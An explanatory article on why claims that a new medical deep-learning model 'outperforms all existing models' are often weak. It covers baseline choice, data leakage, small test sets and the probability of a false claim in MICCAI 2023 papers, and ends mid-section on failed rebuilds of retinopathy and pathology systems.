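# The Reliability of "Outperforms All Existing Models" Claims in Medical Deep Learning

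## How a claim of superiority is made

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs with a great many adjustable numbers, on examples until their outputs match known answers. In medicine, the examples may be chest X-rays, tissue slides or hospital records, and the answers may be diagnoses, outlines of organs or later events such as death. Most papers that introduce a new medical model claim that it outperforms existing ones, and the usual evidence for this outperformance claim is a table of scores. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) describes the common layout, in which the highest average is in bold, often with no measure of uncertainty beside it. Much of the information needed to judge the claim is not in the table.

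### An invented results table

A hypothetical paper describes a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model was tested on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had pneumonia. A real paper would print only the first two columns below, and a reader would have to search the text for the third.

| Model | Accuracy | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | Copied from the paper that introduced Model A |
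| Model B | 0.86 | Re-run with Model B's released code |
| Model C | 0.85 | Re-implemented from the description in Model C's paper |
| **New model** | **0.88** | Measured by the authors |

Models A, B and C are the baselines, the existing or simple methods that authors compare a new model against. The margin is the difference in score between the new model and the best baseline, which is 0.02 here.

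Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly. Suppose the new model flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones. It classifies 160 + 720 = 880 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 0.88. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 160/200 = 0.80. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 720/800 = 0.90. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when illness is rare. A program that declared everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these patients without identifying any of the ill ones.

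All three figures depend on a threshold, because the model gives each patient a score and someone has to decide how high a score counts as ill. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ill patient ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

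Segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a tumour, needs a different measure from classification. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A prediction of 80 pixels that shares 72 with a reference of 100 pixels scores (2 × 72)/(80 + 100) = 0.80. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 72% of the classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, reported accuracy, and 95% of the segmentation papers reported Dice.

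### Where the baseline scores come from

Model A is a copied baseline, meaning that the new paper takes its score from an earlier paper instead of running the method. Copying takes little work, and it has the advantage that the score comes from Model A's inventors, who had every reason to make the model perform well. But the comparison holds only if both papers used the same evaluation protocol, which covers the choice of patients, the split into training and test cases, the preprocessing, the metric and the averaging method.

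Differences between patient groups can account for most of a model's lead. If half the people in Model A's paper had pneumonia, instead of a fifth, the new model would score 0.85 on that group with the same sensitivity and specificity, and its lead over Model A would shrink from four points to one. A different random split can also put easier or harder cases in the test set. Preprocessing matters too, if one team discards blurred images and the other keeps them.

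Studies that report the same metric may not have calculated it the same way. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) cites an analysis of 138 biomedical imaging competitions, three of which had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings. The method of averaging also matters. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives an example of four images with a mean Dice score of 0.7, where averaging by class reveals very poor results on two of the classes. Such differences accumulate in research on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* calls numerical comparison across studies "a nigh-impossible task".

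A team's own earlier scores can mislead in the same way. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on software that builds prediction models automatically within a time limit, describes a case where this nearly happened. The team added a feature to its own tool and reran the comparison, and the tool's wins rose from 70 to 91 of 131 datasets. But the rival program AutoGluon had scored worse on 88 of them in the second run because the machine was busier. The paper concludes that results from different runs are comparable only if every method was rerun together.

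Model B is a re-run baseline: the authors ran it themselves, on the same data and under the same rules as their own model. This removes most of these mismatches, but the two models may still have been tuned with unequal care. Training a network means choosing an image size, a learning rate (how far each example shifts the network's numbers), a stopping point and many other settings. If the authors tried fifty combinations for their own model and ran Model B on its default settings, part of the 0.02 comes from the extra tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control, to be tuned with comparable care and on a stated budget.

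In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) blame "asymmetric efforts" for biased comparisons in medical segmentation. They had inventors train their own algorithms, then scored the algorithms on scans the inventors could not see. The clearest evidence of how much equal effort can matter comes from outside medicine. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) applied the same tuning procedure to competing methods for teaching networks which images are alike, and the differences between the methods shrank considerably.

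Weak baseline scores seem to be common, at least in graph learning, which applies neural networks to data such as molecules and social networks. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method already had a significantly better score on record elsewhere. Some of these gaps may reflect different protocols, which Ritzert's software cannot always detect. In 38.5% of cases, the better score closed at least half the distance between the reported score and the best result known for that dataset.

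Model C is a re-implementation, a method rebuilt from its published description because the original code is missing or unusable. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, call it "delusional" to expect a re-implementation to give exactly the same results as the original. Identical results require the original code and data splits, the random seeds that determine the program's random choices, and possibly the same graphics processor. So if Model C's original paper reported 0.89 and the rebuilt version reaches 0.85, a reader cannot tell whether the original team overstated its result or the second team built a poor copy.

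### Choosing the rivals

Now suppose three more models exist that would score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 on the same 1,000 patients. The new model would then rank fourth of seven. Of the twenty ways to pick three baselines from the other six models, only the one in the table puts the new model first. This can happen without cheating, because the authors may not have known about the stronger models or may have found no code for them.

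In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) looked for this effect in 28 studies, most of which proposed new ways of picking the most informative variables from a dataset. In the papers from before 2010, which averaged 2.6 baselines and 3.4 datasets, the new methods won on every dataset. In the papers from the 2020s, which averaged 7.7 baselines and 11 datasets, they won on 68.5%. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained a third of the variation in how often new methods won. This evidence is only suggestive, because winning also gets harder as a field matures.

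Authors can also make a model look superior by choosing which datasets to test it on. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen forecasting methods and found that an author who hand-picked four datasets could present 46% of the methods as the best. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and 19 of the models came first on at least one. These 19 included a simple decision tree that had the worst average rank of all the models. The ten models with the best average ranks did not differ significantly from one another.

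Authors lean towards flattering choices partly because of how science rewards them. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, point to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Academic careers depend on publications, publishers select methods papers for novelty, and the field prizes "state-of-the-art" results. Researchers may therefore add complexity that does not improve prediction, or explain a fragile result after the fact as if they had expected it.

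Failed attempts go unpublished. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey of 410 much-downloaded computer science papers, in which 97% of the papers that used significance tests reported a significant finding. They think it highly unlikely that only 3% of the original hypotheses had failed. A lucky result is therefore more likely to be published than an unlucky one, even if every author is honest.

### Test patients, leakage and chance

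A network can memorise the cases it trains on, so researchers keep a separate test set that they use only to measure performance. They adjust settings on a third set, the validation set. When patients are few, they often use cross-validation. For example, they might divide 500 patients into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once.

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training or preparation, and it inflates the score. If one X-ray of a person is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network may learn to recognise the person instead of the disease. Leakage also occurs when researchers select variables or rescale the data before dividing it into these sets. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues guarded against this by repeating these steps in each round of cross-validation, using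 only that round's training data.

The problem is harder to detect when it develops slowly, as a researcher repeatedly adjusts a model after checking its cross-validation score. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a demonstration that this habit can produce better-than-chance scores on randomly generated data, where there is nothing to learn.

Even a clean test set is only one sample of patients, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. A 95% confidence interval expresses that imprecision. If researchers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true performance. For an accuracy of 0.88, the interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.90 with 1,000 patients and from about 0.82 to 0.94 with 100. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the width typically shrinks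 with the square root of the number of cases. Halving the width therefore typically takes four times as many patients. They also found that some combinations of task and metric need several thousand cases before the interval itself is reliable, while others need a few dozen.

Model B's interval, about 0.84 to 0.88, overlaps with the new model's, but this does not show whether the difference between them is due to chance. Because both models classified the same patients, a paired comparison is possible, based on the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new model correctly classifies 30 patients that Model B gets wrong, and Model B correctly classifies 10 that the new model gets wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split this uneven about twice in a thousand tries. If the counts were 120 and 100, the margin would still be 0.02, but two equally good models would produce a split that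 uneven about one time in five.

The two situations differ in congruence, the extent to which two models succeed and fail on the same cases. The higher the congruence, the more strongly a given margin suggests that one model is better. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for radiology reports, favors paired tests because they control for the difficulty of each case. Paired tests are usually impossible with a copied baseline, which is reported as an average without each patient's result.

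### Repeating, rebuilding and finding again

A sceptical reader could repeat the result with the authors' code and data, which would expose calculation errors and perhaps leakage. Rebuilding the model from its description is a stricter check because it shows whether the score comes from the method as published or from some unreported detail of the program. Neither check shows whether the new model would still beat Model B on new patients, because that requires collecting new patient data.

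*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) makes slightly different distinctions. Technical replicability means that the same code and data produce the same numbers. Statistical replicability means that the result holds after a change that should not matter, such as another random split. Conceptual replicability means that it holds in a new setting that fits the claim, such as another hospital. A result can pass the technical test and fail the others. For example, code that contains a leak will return the same inflated 0.88 every time.

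Claims of superiority are harder to check in medicine because privacy law and patient confidentiality keep most records inside the hospital, so outsiders often cannot repeat a result. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) gives Google's breast cancer detection model as an example of a system whose results are nearly impossible to verify for this reason. Rebuilding a model is also harder because hospital records need heavy preparation, from choosing patients to handling missing values, and teams do this in different ways and often document it poorly.

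Datasets are also small, because expert annotation is slow and expensive. Bassi and colleagues name three well-known collections of CT scans that each offered fewer than 100 scans for testing. Researchers repeatedly use the same few public collections, and McDermott and colleagues warn that this risks producing methods that work well on little else. Other hospitals use different scanners, record formats and care practices.

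The reference answers are uncertain too. Some datasets take their labels automatically from written reports, so an ill patient can be labelled healthy if a follow-up report omits a known finding. Human experts also disagree. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein et al., 2018) reports that, in one re-analysed competition, replacing one observer's reference outlines with another's changed the rank of almost every team.

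## Conference papers of 2023: margins too small for their test sets

In the invented results table, the new model had a margin of 0.02 on 1,000 patients. The evidence for published models is often weaker. Christodoulou and colleagues examined papers from MICCAI 2023, which accepted 730 of more than 2,300 submissions. They searched titles and abstracts for "classification" and "segmentation" and kept the papers in which one of these was the main task. That left 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper, and two others helped settle disagreements.

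More than 80% of the papers claimed that the new method outperformed existing ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median margin over the second-ranked method was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice score. Among the papers that used a test set, the median size was 500 images for classification (interquartile range 98 to 4,970) and 62 for segmentation (interquartile range 25 to 223).

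Over half of the papers reported no measure of uncertainty. Most of the others reported a standard deviation, but it usually described the spread between cross-validation rounds or training configurations. Only five segmentation papers, and no classification papers, reported the standard deviation on an independent test set, which readers need to judge the margin. By contrast, André and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals when a company submits an AI device for approval.

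### The formula for classification

Christodoulou and colleagues then asked how likely it was, given a paper's printed results, that the second-ranked method was at least as good as the first across the whole population of patients that the test set represents. They call this the probability of a false claim.

For classification, call the first-ranked method A and the second-ranked method B. Every test image falls into one of four groups: both methods are right, only A is right, only B is right, or both are wrong. Images that both get right count equally toward both accuracies, and images that both get wrong count toward neither, so A is more accurate than B exactly when "only A is right" is more common than "only B is right".

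Papers print the two accuracies but not the four counts. The missing piece is the congruence, which for classification is the share of images that both methods get right. With n test images, the two counts that matter are:

x₁ = n × (accuracy of A − congruence)

x₂ = n × (accuracy of B − congruence)

These counts come from one sample of patients, so the true shares, p₁ and p₂, could differ from the observed ones. The team estimated this uncertainty with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what one assumes before seeing the data) with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. Their prior is flat, so it treats every possible combination of the four shares as equally likely. The chance of the observed counts is proportional to p₁ to the power x₁, times p₂ to the power x₂, and so on for the other two groups. Multiplying by a flat prior changes only the scale, so the posterior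 is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that add up to one. Merging the two groups in which the methods agree gives it the parameters x₁ + 1, x₂ + 1 and n − x₁ − x₂ + 2. The team then drew many pairs of p₁ and p₂ from this distribution and counted how often p₁ was no larger than p₂.

Suppose method A has an accuracy of 0.81 and method B 0.80 on 500 images, with a congruence of 0.67. Then x₁ = 500 × 0.14 = 70 and x₂ = 500 × 0.13 = 65. Exactly one method is correct on 135 images, and A is the correct one on 70 of them. The parameters are 71, 66 and 367, and p₂ is at least as large as p₁ in about 33% of draws, so the claim that A is better has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

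This calculation can be done without random draws, because the ratio p₁/(p₁ + p₂) follows a beta distribution with parameters 71 and 66. The chance that the ratio falls below one half is the same 33%.

With 4,000 images and the same accuracies, A alone would be correct on 560 images and B alone on 520, and the probability would fall to 11%. It would reach 5% at about 7,300 images, almost fifteen times the size of the median test set, and 4% at 8,000.

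Christodoulou and colleagues give a lower figure of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median, for a margin of 0.01. The difference seems to come from the accuracy assumed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, rebuilt the calculation and estimated a setting of 0.737 for classification, apparently an accuracy. With accuracies of 0.747 and 0.737 and a congruence of 0.67, exactly one model is correct on only 14% of images, instead of 27%, and 4,000 images are enough to bring the probability just under 5%.

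### The formula for segmentation

A segmentation method gets a Dice score on every image, so the comparison uses the difference between A's score and B's score on each one. The average of these differences is the margin. How far the margin could be off depends on how much the differences vary from image to image, and their standard deviation is:

s = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' Dice scores across images, and r is the correlation between the scores. For segmentation, r plays the role of congruence, and a higher r makes s smaller.

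Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, the typical error of the margin. With a flat prior and normally distributed scores, the true difference follows a t distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails) centred on the reported margin, with the standard error as its scale. The probability of a false claim is the area under this curve below zero.

If one model leads another by 0.01 on 62 images, and their per-image scores each have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.67, the standard deviation of the differences is s = √(0.0225 + 0.0225 − 0.03015) = 0.122. The standard error of the margin is 0.122/√62 = 0.0155. Zero is 0.65 standard errors below the margin, so the probability of a value below zero is about 26%. With 620 images, the standard error shrinks to 0.0049, zero is two standard errors below the margin, and the probability falls to 2%.

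About 400 images would be enough to reach 5% in this example, compared with 7,300 in the classification example. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a segmented image yields an answer for every pixel, while a classified image yields only one. This is why the segmentation papers did better in their analysis despite much smaller test sets. The required number of images also grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it would be about 700 at 0.197, the value Sanchez and colleagues estimated for segmentation.

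The segmentation formula gives the Bayesian probability that A is no better than B, given the observed margin. This is numerically equal to the p-value of a one-sided paired t-test, which is the chance of seeing a margin at least this large if A were no better than B. Researchers more often use two-sided tests, which double the p-value, so a 5% limit on false claims is more lenient than the usual significance test.

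### What the 86% means

Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers gave enough information for the formulas, which required a distinct test set of known size and a reported accuracy or Dice score for at least two methods. Among these, Christodoulou and colleagues found a probability of a false claim above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The probability was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

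Each claim is still more likely right than wrong, because A scored higher and the probability of a false claim under this method therefore never exceeds 50%. The 86% is thus not the share of claims that were false. The published shares allow a rough estimate of how many rankings were wrong. Of the 43 classification papers, 25 had a probability between 30% and 50%, 12 between 5% and 30%, and six below 5%. Multiplying the number of papers in each band by the band's lowest and highest probabilities, then adding the results, gives between 8 and 16 wrong rankings. The same calculation for the 131 segmentation papers gives between 12 and 31.

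The study also has a small sample, at 43 papers. If these represent a larger body of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% figure is about 73% to 93%. Even the lower end supports the conclusion that most such papers lacked the evidence for their ranking.

### Borrowed numbers

No paper reported its congruence, so the team estimated it from other data. For classification, they ran five network designs on 12 tasks, covering eight types of medical image, and used the median congruence, 0.67. For segmentation, they used the scores of 19 methods in the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition with ten tasks, where the median correlation was also 0.67. They predicted missing standard deviations from the average Dice score, using a method that Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues had introduced in *Confidence intervals uncovered*.

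The team checked how much these estimates mattered by repeating the analysis with the upper and lower quartiles of congruence, then with higher and lower standard deviations, and with limits other than 5%. They report that their conclusions held throughout. In the segmentation example above, the lower-quartile correlation of 0.44 raises the probability from 26% to 31%, and the upper-quartile correlation of 0.82 lowers it to 19%.

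Classification is more sensitive because the accuracies limit the possible congruence. Methods with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.80 make errors on 19% and 20% of images, so both must be right on at least 61% and at most 80%. Whenever a borrowed value fell outside such limits, the team moved it to the nearer limit.

In the classification example, this rule would replace the upper quartile, 0.83, with 0.80. Method A would then correctly classify every image that method B does, plus five more, and the probability of a false claim would drop from 33% to under 2%. A less extreme congruence of 0.75 would give a probability of 25%. All three probabilities are consistent with the same reported accuracies.

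The rule has the opposite effect on very accurate methods. Accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 require a congruence of at least 0.89, so the rule would raise the lower quartile, median and upper quartile (0.47, 0.67 and 0.83) to 0.89. A congruence of exactly 0.89 would mean that the two methods never fail on the same image, which is implausible because both are likely to fail on a blurred or mislabelled one. On 500 images the formula would give 25%, but if the methods shared 20 failures, the correct figure would be 11%. For papers with accuracies above roughly 0.92, the check on congruence could not have changed the result, and the estimate is probably too high.

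Outsiders cannot see how many of the 43 papers this affects, because the team published its code but not its data on individual papers. Those data could harm the reputations of the papers' authors, so the team shares them only on reasonable request, subject to approval.

Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The flat prior adds only one to each count, but it assumes that a huge gap between two methods is as likely as a tiny one, and most real gaps in this field seem to be small. A prior based on true differences of about 0.01 in either direction would raise the classification example from 33% to about 43%. The formula also doesn't account for authors who tried several versions of their model on the test set and reported the best.

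The formula also covers only the top two methods. To outperform every existing method, the new one must also beat the third and fourth, and each close rival makes the claim more likely to be wrong.

Finally, both formulas treat test images as independent, although several may come from one patient. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026), which tests a new way to train networks on small brain lesions, gives an extreme example. One of its test sets has 12 scans from only six patients. Even if the new method outperformed a baseline on all six, an exact test would give a p-value of 1/32. Correcting for comparisons with four baselines would raise this to 0.125, so no result on that test set could be significant. The study therefore repeated the comparison on 47 training patients, using cross-validation.

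The same problem may affect the MICCAI papers, whose test sets the team counted in images rather than patients. If the 62 images in the segmentation example came from 31 patients, and each patient's two images had nearly the same scores, the probability of a false claim would be 33% instead of 26%.

### Claims Reloaded

Authors who still have their results for each test case can calculate the actual congruence and standard deviations instead of using values from elsewhere. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where several of the study's authors work, is developing an online toolkit called Claims Reloaded with the research platform Helmholtz Imaging. DKFZ's *False claims estimator* takes a spreadsheet with one row per test case and one column per method. Each cell contains a Dice score for segmentation or the predicted class for classification, with an extra column for the correct class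 in classification.

The toolkit handles only accuracy and Dice, so it cannot assess claims about AUC. DKFZ's *How does it work?* explains that people often regard a probability under 0.05 as robust, but that the right limit depends on context. A value close to 0.5 means the lead may well be noise.

The study behind the toolkit, by Christodoulou and colleagues, does not appear to have a journal version. DKFZ's *Publication and Citation* page cites only the preprint, and the IT University of Copenhagen's research database lists the paper as unpublished.

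### Scores taken at face value

Even with complete data for every case, the probability of a false claim does not show whether the baselines were fair. It is calculated from the reported scores and accounts only for the error that comes from testing on a limited number of patients. If careful tuning would have raised B's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82, the formula still compares A's 0.81 with 0.80. A larger test set makes this worse, because it produces near-certainty that A beats a badly configured version of B.

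Reported scores can depend heavily on the evaluation protocol. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) compared nine networks that separate pneumonia from normal images in a collection of children's chest X-rays. They kept the collection's official test set, which had 618 images after they removed exact duplicates. Two earlier papers had pooled the official training and test images and split them again, and reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. In the new study, the network with the highest AUC had an accuracy of 0.858.

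To see how pooling might affect scores, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier not on the X-rays themselves but only on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 within the training images but 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than guessing. The training images of ill and healthy children had evidently been processed differently, and pooling carries that difference into the test set. The experiment shows that a classifier could score very high without any medical information, though it does not prove that the earlier networks relied on the processing difference.

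Suppose a paper copied the 0.937 as its baseline and reported 0.988 for its own model on 618 images. The formula would put the probability of a false claim at practically zero, but it does not account for the fact that the two scores came from different evaluations, or that both might be inflated.

Vangala and colleagues also changed one choice at a time on the official test set. Eight of their networks were pretrained on other data. Researchers can either freeze such a network and train only its final layer, or fine-tune all of it. Fine-tuning instead of freezing changed the AUC by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103. The network ViT-B/16 ranked first when fine-tuned but fourth when frozen.

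The paper states that these effects exceed the differences between the eight networks, which it puts at 0.026. But its results table shows fine-tuned AUCs from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081, which is larger than the average effect of fine-tuning. The results do support a related finding about thresholds. Using a threshold chosen on validation data, instead of the default of 0.5, changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, while the eight networks differed by only 0.060 with the chosen thresholds.

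Similar problems affect a much larger collection, ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, identifies two groups of papers that report results on ChestX-ray14 but don't cite each other. The average AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.828 in one group and from 0.849 to 0.870 in the other, although both groups give the same numbers of training and test images. Qiu concludes that better methods don't explain the gap. An author who took a baseline from the first group and followed the practices of the second could report an AUC gain of 0.02 without improving the method.

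### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance as well. A network starts from random numbers and processes its examples in random order, so training the same design twice produces two different models. André and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty about one trained model from the uncertainty about the whole training procedure. A hospital that buys a finished model needs to know the uncertainty about that model. But a paper that introduces a method claims that the method itself is better, which should still be true when the model is trained again.

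Sanchez and colleagues added this variation to the formulas. For segmentation, they added the squares of the two methods' run-to-run standard deviations to the square of the standard error. They chose 0.01 as a typical standard deviation, based on earlier studies that trained the same model repeatedly. Unlike the squared standard error, the added terms do not shrink as the test set grows. For the two examples, this approach gives the following approximate probabilities of a false claim.

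| Comparison | Test images | Test-set chance only | With run-to-run variation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.81 against 0.80 | 500 | 33% | 36% |
| Accuracy 0.81 against 0.80 | 4,000 | 11% | 27% |
| Accuracy 0.81 against 0.80 | 8,000 | 4% | 26% |
| Dice margin of 0.01 | 62 | 26% | 32% |
| Dice margin of 0.01 | 620 | 2% | 25% |

Even an infinite test set would leave the probability at 24%. The remedy is to train each method several times and compare the averages. Ten runs of each would lower the probability in the last row to about 7%. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers who compare single models need a margin of more than 0.03 to be confident.

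That conclusion depends heavily on the value of 0.01. The studies behind it found values from 0.002 to 0.024, and at 0.002 the last row would be 4%. Their test sets had only 16 to 188 images, so a few different predictions can change the score. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for larger test sets, where they expect less variation. The classification values also describe variation in AUC, which need not match variation in accuracy.

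Qiu used a large test set, the 25,596 official test images of ChestX-ray14. Ranjan, Paul and colleagues had earlier trained a network once at each of five levels of augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and reported a better score at every step. Qiu trained three times at each level. All five averages were within 0.01 of the published scores, and most of the improvement again came in the first two steps.

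The original paper had the fourth level 0.0002 above the third, but Qiu's average put it 0.0027 below. Runs at the same level had standard deviations of 0.0007 to 0.0013, several times the original 0.0002 margin, so the published differences among the top three levels were too small to distinguish from chance. These deviations were still far below 0.01, which supports the expectation that variation between runs shrinks on larger test sets.

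An average over many findings can hide larger variation in individual ones. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the networks Qiu trained, the standard deviation between runs was 0.003 for the average AUC over the 14 findings but 0.030 for the AUC on hernia, which had only 128 positive training images. A claim about a rare disease therefore needs more runs than a claim about the average.

Even a proper significance test can give a different result when the model is retrained. Qiu compared two ways of marking where on an X-ray a disease appears, one of which relied on a trained classifier. Qiu trained the classifier three times and each time ran a paired test on the same 984 marked findings. The p-values were 0.855, 0.004 and 0.024. A researcher who had trained only once could have reported either a significant difference or none. Qiu's rule for claims of superiority is to report the largest of the three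 p-values.

The pneumonia networks in the study by Vangala and colleagues varied more than Qiu's averages did. The three best had AUCs of 0.974, 0.970 and 0.969, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.008 over three runs, so their order means little. Balanced accuracy varied even more. ResNet-50 came first with 0.828 and ConvNeXt-T second with 0.820, but ConvNeXt-T's standard deviation was 0.035, more than four times the margin between them.

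Some developers now measure this variation before they decide what counts as an improvement. *Nanopath* (2026), a project on models for tissue slides, trained two versions of its model three times each on a fixed data split. The final scores had standard deviations of 0.0023 and 0.0004, or 0.0017 when pooled. Based partly on these six runs, the developers accept an improvement as reliable only if it reaches 0.004. If the pooled figure is right, rerunning an unchanged model would produce a gain that large about one time in twenty.

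## Eye screening and pathology slides: rebuilding published systems from their papers

The calculations on the MICCAI papers assumed the reported scores were accurate. Three teams re-implemented published systems to check whether they could reach such scores.

### A detector for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the back of each eye and refer patients with moderate or worse disease to a specialist. In 2016 Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for detection of diabetic retinopathy* in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their detector for moderate or worse disease had an AUC of 0.991 on 9,963 photographs from EyePACS, a US screening provider, and 0.990 on the 1,748 photographs of Messidor-2, a public benchmark.

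The original team had not released its code, and its training photographs were private. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, rebuilt the detector from its published description. They used the same network design and image size and, like the original team, averaged the predictions of ten networks.

| Test photographs | Original AUC | Rebuilt AUC | 95% interval of the rebuild |
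|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 to 0.956 |
| Messidor-2 | 0.990 | 0.853 | 0.835 to 0.871 |

The gap on Messidor-2 would matter in a clinic. At the threshold meant to catch most disease, the original detector flagged 96.1% of the diseased cases and wrongly flagged 6.1% of the others. The rebuilt detector flagged 81.8% of the diseased cases and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for the choice of test photographs to explain these differences.

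The two teams used different data, however. Gulshan and colleagues developed their detector on 118,419 photographs from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals, with each photograph graded several times by ophthalmologists. Voets and colleagues used 57,146 EyePACS photographs from a public competition, each graded once, and took their EyePACS test photographs from the same competition. For Messidor-2 they had the original photographs, but the public grades gave only one grade per patient, that of the worse eye. A detector that correctly called the better eye healthy could therefore be counted as missing a case.

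Voets and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. The first was poor image quality. One member of the team judged 19.9% of the competition photographs too poor to grade, but training without them did not raise the scores. The second was a difference in training settings, which Gulshan's team had not published when the rebuilding began. After Gulshan's team published them in a later paper, Voets and colleagues retrained their networks and the results improved considerably. The table shows the scores from this second attempt, so the gap was even larger at first, and part of it came from the incomplete description of the training settings.

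They thought the smaller training set was an unlikely cause, because the original study had found that performance levelled off at around 40,000 photographs. They could not test the effect of grading because they had only one grade for each photograph. The original study included an experiment with fewer grades per photograph, but its network had a specificity of 100% on the training photographs and 65% on the test photographs. The network had evidently overfitted, and nobody could tell how much of the loss came from overfitting and how much from having fewer grades.

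In private correspondence, the original authors suggested that the main cause was training on a single collection, which ties a network to that collection's cameras and patients. In their earlier experiments, this had changed the AUC by as much as 10%. Voets and colleagues had no second collection to test this explanation, but their results fit it. The same ten networks fell short by 0.040 on EyePACS, the source they had trained on, and by 0.137 on Messidor-2. Most of the second gap must come from a difference between the test sets, such as the cameras or the per-patient grades. A mistake in the training code would not obviously affect one test set so much more than the other.

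Voets and colleagues could not rule out that the original study contained an error or that they had misread it. But they did not think their result invalidated the main finding, because other teams had also detected the disease with deep learning, and US regulators had approved one such system in 2018. This evidence supports the general claim that deep learning can detect the disease, but it is much weaker support for an AUC of 0.99, because those teams tested on different data.

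A later survey, *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes the rebuild and then lists three reasons why the early scores were hard to reproduce. One is leakage between photographs of a patient's two eyes, which Voets and colleagues did not report finding. This leakage also could not explain the larger gap, because neither team trained on photographs from Messidor-2.

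### Three systems for finding cancer in slides

Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, avoided the problem of different data by rebuilding three systems with the same public slides the original teams had used. They wrote all the code themselves from the published papers. The slides came from Camelyon, competitions held in 2016 and 2017 for finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The first system had won the 2016 competition, the second came from the team that led the 2017 rankings (Lee and colleagues), and the third had the best published results on the 2016 slides (Liu and colleagues).

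A Camelyon slide measures about 110,000 by 50,000 pixels, too large for a network to process at once. All three systems therefore cut it into small patches and train a network to tell tumour patches from normal ones. They arrange the network's outputs as a heatmap, which they use to decide whether the slide contains cancer and, in two of the systems, where it is. The 2017 system also combines several slides into a result for each patient.

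| System | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 winner | AUC for slides, validation set | 0.925 | 0.891 |
| 2016 winner | AUC for slides, test set | 0.923 | 0.493 |
| Liu and colleagues | AUC for slides, validation set | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| Liu and colleagues | AUC for slides, test set | 0.967 | 0.718 |
| Lee and colleagues | Kappa for patients | 0.96 | 0.12 |

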